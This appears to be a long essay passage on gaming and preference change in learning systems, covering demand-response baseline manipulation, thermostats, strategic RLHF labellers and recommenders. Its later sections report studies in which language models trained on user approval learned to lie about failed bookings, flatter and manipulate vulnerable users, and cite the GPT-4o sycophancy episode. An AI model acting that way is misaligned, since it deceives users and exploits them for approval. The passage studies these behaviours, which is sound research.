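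More generally, a customer who uses x extra kWh on each of n baseline days, at a price p, and then takes part in m events with a reward r per kWh will gain:

Gain = x(m·r − n·p)

Inflating the baseline pays whenever m·r is greater than n·p. The gain is proportional to the extra use, x, so a customer who would gain from a little extra use would gain more from a lot. The customer also doesn't have to cut its use during events. With a baseline of 5 kWh, the household could use its normal 3 kWh during events and collect $2 each time.

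Programmes commonly leave event days out of the average because counting them would lower the baselines of customers who made real cuts, and those customers would then earn less for the next cut. But the same rule can keep a false baseline in place for months.

### The paper mill, the gas plant and the ballpark

The best-documented cases involve businesses. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes a paper mill in Lincoln, Maine, that generated part of its own electricity. In July 2007 its owner, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, joined a New England programme that calculated a new customer's baseline from five business days, between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. On each of those days, the mill turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before seven, bought the difference from the grid, and turned the generator back up just after six. This raised its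 grid purchases during the measured hours from about 16 megawatts to 19, at an extra cost of roughly $10,000.

The mill then returned to its normal routine and offered to reduce its use on almost every working day. The grid operator accepted nearly all the offers, and each accepted day was left out of the rolling average, so the baseline seldom changed. Lincoln had checked with the company that enrolled it that accepted days would be left out. Lincoln's share was 85% of the $5,015 the operator paid for the first day, and at that rate it would have recovered its $10,000 on the third day. By February 2008, when a higher minimum price stopped its offers from being accepted automatically, Lincoln had received $379,016.

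FERC found that this was deliberate manipulation and imposed a $5 million penalty. Lincoln had denied setting out to create a misleading baseline. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), the company, by then bankrupt, eventually admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. The mill's use of its generator is therefore not in dispute, but the case settled before a court ruled on FERC's finding about its intent. Another Maine mill, Rumford Paper, agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*.

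Linde did much the same on a larger scale at an Indiana plant that uses up to 330 megawatts to separate air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. Its grid operator calculated baselines from certain days within the previous 45 and normally left out event days. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38 event days. It planned its production accordingly and collected payments while running at the lower level it had already scheduled. From 2020 it also ran some equipment solely to raise the baseline and vented the gases produced.

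In the formula above, n is 7 and m is 38 for Linde's plan. Buying extra electricity would have paid off even if the reward per kWh had been only a fifth of the price. Linde made about $48.5 million in net revenue from the programme between 2017 and 2022, and agreed to give it up and pay a $10.5 million penalty. It accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation. FERC's staff concluded, without alleging fraud, that Linde had broken a market rule requiring it to change its output when the operator accepted an offer, because it never used less electricity than it had already planned to.

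A short baseline can make gaming very easy. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, allowed a method that compared a customer's electricity use during an emergency with its use in the hours before and after. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' baseball stadium, responded in September 2010 when PJM declared an emergency that would begin in two hours. The stadium immediately switched on its lights, although there was no Orioles game that day, which increased demand just when the grid was about to run short. Stadium staff later testified that Enerwise, the company that had enrolled the stadium, had told them to turn on everything they could before such events.

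Witnesses told PJM about the lights, and neither the stadium nor Enerwise received any payment that year based on the extra use. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty without admitting or denying the violations, which also included registering two backup generators that could not reliably run together.

Enforcement cases can't show how common the practice is, because they include only the customers someone noticed. *Money for Nothing*, an econometric study of these programmes, found statistical support for inflated baselines even before FERC increased the incentive to inflate them. But a baseline can be too high without anyone gaming it. A factory that offers reductions on days it already expects to be quiet will appear to have cut its use, even if it did nothing to raise the earlier average.

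Other frauds in energy markets don't involve this kind of inference. According to E&E News' *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*, FERC concluded in 2026 that American Efficient had claimed credit for fake energy-efficiency resources. The company denies wrongdoing. The Lincoln mill's meter readings, by contrast, were accurate but led to a false conclusion.

### Suspicions about households

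There is much less evidence that households game their baselines. Citing earlier work, Kane and Sharma mention that people may turn up their heating before an event so that the utility's cut starts from a higher setting. Their own thermostat records contained too few such events to draw any conclusion. Even a clear rise beforehand would not necessarily mean gaming, because someone who expects four cool hours has an honest reason to warm the house first.

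A household also has less to gain than Linde, which had staff who could calculate the ideal length of a spike and stood to gain millions of dollars. The household in the worked example has to waste electricity for ten days to end up a dollar ahead after two events, and it may not know whether a second event is coming. Widespread gaming by households is therefore less likely where the rewards are small, but this conclusion is based on their incentives, not on observations of what they do.

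*Genie*, the study of office thermostats, gives some direct evidence about people with more control than usual. The researchers gave occupants of a university computer science building a web application that could change the temperature by 3 degrees Fahrenheit in either direction, while the wall thermostats were designed to allow only 1 degree. The application could also run the heating or cooling for up to 14 hours outside the normal schedule, instead of two. Over 21 months, 220 people registered.

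The researchers found no sign that people abused the system. Settings in the application varied less than those on the wall thermostats, with a standard deviation of 2.0 degrees compared with 3.5. The building manager had widened the range of many wall thermostats after complaints. Offices with the application used 3.4% more energy overall and 31.6% more at weekends, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the weekend increase to people making themselves comfortable while they worked.

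This should reassure a manager who fears that wider control will send every office to an extreme, but it is a weak test of gaming. *Genie* did not learn anyone's preferences or pay its users, so someone who entered a false setting would have gained nothing and made their own room uncomfortable. The occupants had chosen to register and could generally control only their own offices. Usage logs survived for 122 of them and covered 13 of the 21 months.

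### When both sides want accuracy

Computer scientists call a related problem strategic classification. The 2016 paper *Strategic Classification*, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models it as a game. An institution first publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person then decides whether a favourable decision is worth the money or effort of changing how they appear. The institution wants to classify people correctly, so it has to choose a rule that will still be accurate after people respond to it.

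Suppose a lender's good customers all have true scores of 60 or more. A loan is worth 2 units to an applicant, and raising the score costs 0.2 units per point without making the applicant any more likely to repay. With a cut-off of 60, anyone with a true score above 50 gains by raising it to 60. The lender can restore its accuracy by moving the cut-off to 70, which only applicants with true scores of 60 or more can reach without spending more than the loan is worth. But a good customer with a true score of 65 must now spend 1 unit on raising it or be refused.

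Every loan applicant wants the loan, whatever their true score, and every customer in a baseline programme would like a higher baseline. Personalisation is different because the best outcome depends on the person. Someone who lives alone and likes 21 degrees gains nothing from a thermostat that infers 24. The thermostat is meant to estimate the owner's preference accurately, and the owner benefits when it does, so the owner has a reason to teach it what they like.

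That shared interest can break down when the system has an additional aim. If a thermostat saves energy by setting the temperature two degrees below what it infers the owner wants, an owner who wants 21 degrees has to make it infer 23. A shop that adjusts its prices to each customer gives people who love a product a reason to look indifferent, even though they still want good recommendations. The shop can then mistake their attempt to get a lower price for a lack of interest.

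### Steering a shared language model

When people share a system that learns from their preferences, each has a reason to exaggerate what they want. Millions of people may share a language model, which companies train partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labellers compare pairs of answers, a program estimates one set of scores from all their comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A labeller who wants the model to behave in a particular way might therefore misreport a preference to outweigh the other labellers.

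*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that labellers who understand how the system combines their answers have an incentive to answer strategically. It cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the usual method of combining answers can act like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for each rival ranked below it. Under this rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, however good that rival is.

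*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the possible gain is easy to calculate. It assumes that a labeller values an answer as a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between labellers. The features chosen here to make the paper's numbers concrete are brevity and references. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no references. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about references. The system picks the answer with the higher total value to the two labellers.

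| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first labeller | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second labeller | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first labeller reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the system chooses A. The first labeller can change this by pretending to dislike references, which lowers the reported value of A to zero. The system then chooses B, so the first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

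Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, the labeller strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about. This constructed worst case doesn't indicate how much harm a typical strategic labeller would do.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k labellers can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. Their proof uses the classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options.

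Following one labeller can greatly lower the average value of the chosen answer. Suppose the labeller who decides values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while nine others value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method chooses X, which has an average value of 0.1, although Y's average is 0.999. According to the paper's summary, any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse" than the best one, but this too describes the worst case. If all ten labellers preferred X, following one of them would not lower the average value.

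### Medians, votes and lotteries

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that uses medians, which also help with a shared thermostat. Suppose three housemates want 18, 19 and 21 degrees. If the thermostat averages their settings, the third housemate can get 21 by setting 26. If it uses the median, the room stays at 19 whether the third housemate sets 21 or 30. The third housemate can change the median only by setting something below 19, which would make the room colder.

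Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the medians those margins allow. To protect the medians from gaming, the researchers also assume that the model's average behaviour can vary freely on each feature within fixed limits. That assumption fails if, for example, adding references always makes an answer longer.

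Even then the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can shift a median and leave something to gain from a false report. The limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The limit on the loss of welfare has two main parts:

Loss ≲ √(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, and the expression leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More labellers reduce the first part but increase the second. With ten times as many labellers, each would need to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same. The formula is an upper limit, so the method may need far less data in practice. The method also needs a record of which person made each comparison, and somebody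 with several accounts would count several times in the median.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make a similar assumption about people's preferences but leave out the problem of estimating them. They prove that settling each choice between two answers by a vote that records only which answer each person prefers is strategyproof. Another strategyproof method is to pick a person at random for each choice and answer as they would. Each person affects only the choices for which they are picked, so a false report could only make those choices worse for them. They also show that a single model that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other can match this lottery's average effects, or come as close to them as desired.

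Both methods ignore how strongly people feel. If 90 people slightly prefer one answer and 10 would be badly harmed by it, the 90 will usually prevail. In the worst case, the methods lose almost all the achievable welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller losses when they applied the lottery to preferences they had estimated from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. But some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

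They also find that exaggerating a true preference can benefit a labeller under ordinary pooled feedback, which makes it unclear what counts as an honest answer. In the noisy-choice model, someone with a slight preference for one answer might choose it 60% of the time. If they choose it every time instead, no single answer is a lie, but the answers together suggest a stronger preference. With ten equally weighted labellers and only this choice to learn, the trained model will give that answer 4 percentage points more often. A careful labeller who makes no mistakes would have the same effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining misreporting as answering according to a different set of preferences, rather than as changing individual answers.

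Other models lead to different conclusions. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses two parties who repeatedly select a model's outputs for further training, and proves that neither can gain in the long run by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) allows some gain but bounds it, assuming that each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer. These results show when misreporting could help under particular rules, but they are not evidence that labellers do it. A labeller who wanted to misreport would need some idea of the rule and of what the others were reporting.

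Paying for honesty is another possibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which can encourage truthful answers when nobody can check them directly. These schemes suit labellers who care mainly about money, but someone determined to change the model might give up the payment.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check on feedback from ordinary users, who have no contract and may not be paying attention. The system shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives less weight to users who often choose the worse model's answer. This should help filter out people who click at random. But a strategic user could answer most comparisons honestly and misreport only on the topic they cared about. The check might also reduce the influence of an honest user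 with unusual tastes.

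## When the preference itself changes

Preference change means that what a person wants changes, not just how they act on it. A labeller who exaggerates a preference still wants the same thing, as does a thermostat owner who sits through a cold evening to keep that evening from affecting the schedule. When a preference does change, the record of the person's past behaviour goes out of date, and the system that keeps the record may have helped cause the change.

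### Three explanations for a new setting

Suppose a man installs a learning thermostat in January, and by March he has lowered the night-time setting from 18°C to 16°C. He may have come to prefer a colder bedroom, he may still prefer 18°C but have lowered the setting after a large heating bill, or he may have wanted 16°C all along but rarely set it until he could do so from his phone.

The thermostat records a move from 18 to 16 in every case, but his ideal temperature, θ, has changed only in the first. The thermostat should therefore treat its older data differently in each case. If he has come to like 16, the old settings were right but are now out of date. If the phone just made him quicker to act, they never showed what he wanted. If he was reacting to the bill, they still show what he finds comfortable, and he may go back to them when prices fall.

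Some Nest owners found it easier to act on a wish they already had. Yang and colleagues report that P15 and P23, the couple with two Nests, no longer had to phone their housekeeper to check that she had adjusted the temperature after cleaning. The couple had wanted the saving before they had a Nest. P5 wrote in his diary that what really changed his household's behaviour was being able to set the Nest to Away, or turn it off, while they were out.

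A pilot by the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity in the Pacific Northwest, is much harder to interpret. Kelsven and Weber's *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes how the agency and a local utility installed Nest thermostats in 176 homes with heat pumps around Pasco, Washington. They put meters in 13 of the homes and got usable data from eight. After installation, the average indoor temperature rose in two of these eight homes and fell in six. The mean fall, about 0.5 degrees Fahrenheit, was not statistically significant.

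At site 3, the household had been lowering the heating to 64 degrees Fahrenheit (18 Celsius) at night, and afterwards the night setting was 60. At site 1, the settings had varied between 73 and 76 with no apparent order, dropping to between 68 and 70 at night. This continued for ten days after installation, and then the setting became a steady 75, with 71 at night.

Kelsven and Weber conclude that people chose to move their settings in both directions. At site 1, though, the Nest may have made some of the changes automatically. Its learned schedule takes about a week to form, so a regular pattern that appears on the tenth day could be a more regular version of the household's earlier settings, though not an exact copy, since 71 is above the old night-time range. The meters recorded temperatures and electric current, which don't show whether a person or the thermostat changed a setting.

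The colder nights at site 3 fit all three explanations. The household may have come to like 60 degrees, wanted to save money, or found it easier to let the house get cold once a thermostat could warm it by morning. Most homes had only two to four weeks of data from before installation, and spring was approaching. Some participants worked for the utility or had friends who did, which might have made them keener to economise. The heat pumps also ran in longer bursts after installation, averaging 29.8 minutes instead of 13.6, so the same setting may have felt different.

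To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to ask people how comfortable they were at several temperatures, before and after installation, and then remove the suspected cause.

| Explanation | Comfort ratings | What happens when the cause is removed |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants something new | The most comfortable temperature has moved | They keep the new setting, whatever the price and the controls |
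| They want the same but act differently | No change | They return to the old setting when, for example, heating gets cheaper |
| They find it easier to act | No change | They return to the old setting if they get their old thermostat back |

A log of whether each change came from the dial, the phone or the algorithm would settle the doubt about site 1. Giving the Nest to randomly chosen households would separate its effect from the season's, but would not by itself show which explanation was right.

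### How far comfort shifts with exposure

There is good evidence that the temperature people find comfortable depends on what they are used to. Richard de Dear and Gail Brager, in *Developing an Adaptive Model of Thermal Comfort and Preference* (1998), pooled about 21,000 sets of survey answers and measurements from 160 buildings on four continents. For each building they estimated the temperature at which people felt neither warm nor cool, and compared it with the weather outside. In buildings where people relied on opening windows, the relationship that later entered the American comfort standard was:

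Comfortable indoor temperature = 17.8 + 0.31 × average outdoor temperature

When the average outdoor temperature rises from 15°C to 25°C, the comfortable indoor temperature rises from about 22.5°C to 25.6°C. In centrally air-conditioned buildings, it hardly changes.

Part of this shift is behaviour, since someone in a T-shirt is comfortable in a warmer room than someone in a jumper without having changed what they like. De Dear and Brager calculated that clothing and air movement explained roughly half of the shift in the buildings with open windows. They attributed the rest mainly to psychology, including what people expect and how much control they have. Only that remainder could be preference change, and even there the comparison is mostly between different people in different places. People in hot climates also often like to feel slightly cool, so the temperature at which someone feels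 neither warm nor cool is not always the one they would choose.

Researchers also disagree about what people adapt to. In *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model* (2020), Parkinson, de Dear and Brager use 60,321 survey records to argue that people in air-conditioned buildings adapt too, because the exposure that matters is mostly indoors, where people spend their time. If so, a thermostat helps to set the preference it is learning. But indoor temperatures could also match the temperatures people find comfortable because people who like warmth heat their rooms more. And an average over thousands of people is a poor guide to any one of them, as Kang and colleagues found when the standard formula missed most of their dissatisfied respondents.

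The woman who forgot for two days to raise her heating from 64 to 70 degrees Fahrenheit wrote in her diary that "people do adapt to the temperature and can tolerate a wide range". Her two days are better evidence of tolerance than of adaptation. She hadn't noticed the cold, but nothing suggests that she had come to like 64, and her husband had complained about it. If they had lived at 64 all winter and then found 70 stuffy, their preference would have changed.

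A controller that gradually shifts to cheaper settings, as ACHE did with its lights, could therefore be finding the limit of what a person tolerates or slowly changing that limit.

### How a system can gain by changing people

Researchers who worry about this make an argument with three premises:

1. The system serves preferences that it has learned from people's behaviour.
2. Its actions change some of those preferences.
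3. Its designers score it on how satisfied people are, judged by the preferences they have at the time.

The system can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by changing their preferences to ones it can easily satisfy. A controller scored on comfort and energy use does better with an owner who likes 19 degrees than with one who likes 21, so its score rises if the second owner comes to like 19.

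Nobody has to intend this, because training by trial and error keeps whatever scored well. Companies may also intend it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system moves people's preferences towards ones that are commercially or politically valuable. But the argument shows only that the system can gain in this way. It will do so only if some preferences are easier to satisfy than others and the training searches widely enough to find actions that change people. The argument applies only weakly to the method in Nest's patent, which copies turns of the dial and doesn't search for a high score. It applies more strongly to a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over months.

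In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences change in response to a recommender. The users choose items by a noisy-choice rule, and their preferences then drift towards ones they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily. Users with some preferences choose more predictably than others, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

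The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one, which maximised total engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the recommended items by the preferences users had at the time, by those they had started with, and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
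|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender produced the most engagement, but with items that its users would originally have given a slightly negative value. For the bottom row, the researchers trained it on the sum of all three scores, so it naturally did better on the other two. The more informative result is that engagement fell by about 30%.

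No real platform can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried estimating them. They trained a model to predict users' choices from past recommendations, and used its simulated users to train new recommenders. The penalised recommender's three scores added up to 15.52 when measured by users' true preferences, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem.

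The simulation shows that the premises can lead to the conclusion, but the researchers designed it to reward changing people's preferences. They acknowledge that real settings may not be like this, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

### Doing nothing is not neutral

Showing that a system changed someone's preferences requires an estimate of what those preferences would have been without it. In the 2022 simulation, the researchers used random recommendations for this estimate and called the result the "natural" shift in preferences. They would have liked to know how preferences develop in people who can see everything on offer, and chose randomness as a practical substitute, although a random feed also influences the people who watch it.

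The same problem arises with a thermostat. If it is switched off, its owners get used to a cold house, and if it holds 20 degrees all winter, they may get used to 20, so no setting provides a neutral baseline for their preferences. Researchers can still compare two controllers, and might find that people prefer 19 degrees after a winter with one and 21 after a winter with the other. This would show that the controllers affect preferences differently, but not which preference is really the person's own.

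A different objection is that people often want to change. They hire tutors and therapists to help them do so, and someone who takes up running hopes to start enjoying it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which is mostly about the harms of language models competing for audiences, acknowledges that outputs that shape preferences might even be beneficial if they help people flourish. This objection doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, since a system may still gain by changing people, but it does mean that a rule against all influence would prohibit much of what people want from such systems.

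### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem mathematically. The usual model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Theirs lets θ, which here covers a person's beliefs and moods as well as their preferences, change from one step to the next:

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

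The transition function gives the probability of the next state of the world, s, and the person's next preferences, θ, given the present ones and the system's action a. The reward R depends on θ, so the same event can be good by a person's preferences today and bad by their preferences next month. Even if θ is treated as part of the state of the world, someone still has to decide which θ to use when judging the event.

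In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates the idea, so the first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. Leaving him alone is worth 0. Over three steps, the theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the preferences he holds at each step, and −300 by his original ones. Over two steps, they total 0 by the first measure, so a system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by starting.

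Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system scored by the user's current preferences will gain from causing the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead. But a system that plans over a short period may favour clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and ignores the later loss of trust.

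The paper compares eight standards for whose preferences count, and finds a case against each.

| Preferences that count | Where the standard fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Those they have at the end | It ignores every earlier objection, so any change pays if the person ends up approving |
| Those they had at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown, or make them miserable for an old ambition |
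| Those they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on altering how preferences would have developed | It may permit little except doing nothing |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | It permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
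| All the sets the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will dislike being one once he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there after he comes to dislike it. It therefore changes his preferences, although designers might have chosen initial preferences as the standard because they seem to give a system no reason to change anyone.

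The most cautious standard, the last in the table, allows influence only when every version of the person would welcome it. Bob's original self wants no conspiracy theories and his later self wants as many as possible, so no influence meets this standard and the system must leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can apply to a change most people would approve of. Suppose the system offers Bob piano practice, which he hates at first and later loves. The first session is worth −100 and each later one 100, exactly as before. A standard based only on these numbers therefore cannot allow the piano practice and forbid the conspiracy theories. It would have to consider something else, perhaps whether Bob asked for lessons or whether he knew how they would change him.

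*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements change between surveys. A system should follow the change if they have thought harder about the question, but may be right to ignore it if they were distracted, so it needs information about why their answers changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers measure how a system changes people's preferences over time and limit this influence. They would still have to decide which kinds of influence to limit.

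### Language models trained on approval

Language models can learn from users' feedback, for example when users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year, on feedback from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

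After a few rounds of training, the system encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rewarded support. When a flight booking failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful advice, it learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

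Some of these examples don't involve preference change. The false booking exploits what users can't see, and the drug user already wanted drugs. The example closest to preference change is a set of conversations in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who tried it would have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to play down the risks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The model also didn't plan far ahead, because they trained it on conversations of one or two steps after training on longer ones proved unstable.

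Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings but increased the subtle discouragement. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely differed.

Something milder soon happened with real users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy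 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that approval can be a poor guide to what serves people, but it doesn't show that the model changed what they wanted, because they may have liked flattery already.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and seemed to regret it. Users who appeared to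 have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

Training on these ratings could therefore reward some harmful influence, but companies can filter them first. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (a program that scores answers during training) that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence. The share of harmful answers changed little.

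The best evidence that a language model can change what people want is a randomised trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned participants to versions at random.

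At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet by the end of the month, people given the warmer versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and were sadder when conversations ended. The versions were assigned at random, so the warmth must have caused the difference between the groups. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on people's inclination to seek AI companionship a month later.

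Some people may just have discovered an existing preference by trying a kind of company that was new to them. That explanation is less complete because the appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, and estimated that the warmer versions added one extra person to this group for every 23 who used them. Using a warmer version for four weeks did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

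These people's ratings would count against the warm model, but their intention to come back would count in its favour. The trial didn't test which of these a company's training would follow, because the model did not learn from the participants. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) considers the case where models do learn from their users, and each new model learns from preferences that earlier models helped to form.

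## Where mutual adaptation settles

Michael Mozer reported that living with ACHE, the system he built to run his house, made his schedule more regular. ACHE heated the house for the times it predicted he would be there, and he felt compelled to go home because of those predictions.

Mozer considered this mutual training a virtue, and regular hours make a house cheaper to heat. If a man is equally likely to come home at any time between five and nine, and wants the house warm whenever he arrives, the system has to have it warm by five and will keep it warm with nobody in it for two hours on average. If he always comes home at six, the system doesn't have to keep an empty house warm.

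Being predictable to ACHE did not necessarily mean that the resident was well served. ACHE's costs covered energy and discomfort, but not having to leave a dinner with friends early. If he went home when he would rather have stayed out, ACHE's forecast came true and its costs fell, just as they would have if he had been glad of a reason to stop working. He could not use a light switch to tell ACHE that he would rather be somewhere else.

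Mozer's new hours were a case of accommodation. They broke the exogeneity assumption because they depended partly on the system's forecast of them. His tastes may not have changed. He was also an unusual occupant, because he had designed the system and knew it was making forecasts.

### Three homes with automated heating

People who know less about their heating may feel no such pull. *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system* (Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson, 2017) describes five people in three homes who lived with a learning system for about six months. Each room had an electric heater and a motion sensor. An algorithm estimated the probability that someone would be in the room during each ten-minute period of the day, and built a separate heating schedule for each room and day of the week. A phone app let people change the temperature, say how warm they felt, or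 enter the dates of a trip.

The researchers do not report that anyone kept more regular hours to suit the system. The occupants mostly used the app as a remote switch, turning a heater on when they felt cold and off when they felt hot. They opened 1.8% of the 3,059 notifications the system sent. When the system detected someone in a room unexpectedly, it sent a prompt asking whether to heat the room. Occupants answered only 38 of these prompts, and about 84% of the answers were refusals.

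Carl (the names are pseudonyms) had the opposite attitude to Mozer's. He dressed as he liked and then wanted to "get the building to adjust around me". He had often worked late at night, and after he stopped, his lounge heater still came on at two in the morning. He noticed that the system was following his old routine and found this frustrating, but he did not go back to that routine.

In another home, the notifications let Diane see from her office when Paul got up, and she once noticed that he had left the university earlier than he had said he would. Being observed by a partner could be a stronger reason to change habits than a warm house, though the researchers don't report that Paul changed his.

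This is a weak test of Mozer's claim, because the researchers did not tell participants until the final interview that a computer had been making some of the heating decisions. People are unlikely to change their routines to suit a forecast they don't know about. The trial also ran from February to July, when heating mattered less and less, and one of the flats rarely needed any. But the study does show that people can live with a learning system for months without becoming more regular to suit it. P4, the Nest owner who walked past his thermostat every hour, changed his behaviour because he knew about the sensor and wanted to keep his house from getting hot.

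### Predictions that change what they predict

ACHE's forecast helped bring Mozer home, which made the forecast more accurate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

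According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would respond to an authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

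The same argument works for a man whose arrival time at home is being forecast. Suppose he always arrives between five and nine, whatever the forecast. If the forecast is five, he arrives at five or later, and if it is nine, he arrives at nine or earlier. So if his arrival time changes without jumps as the forecast moves from five to nine, the two must be equal at some point.

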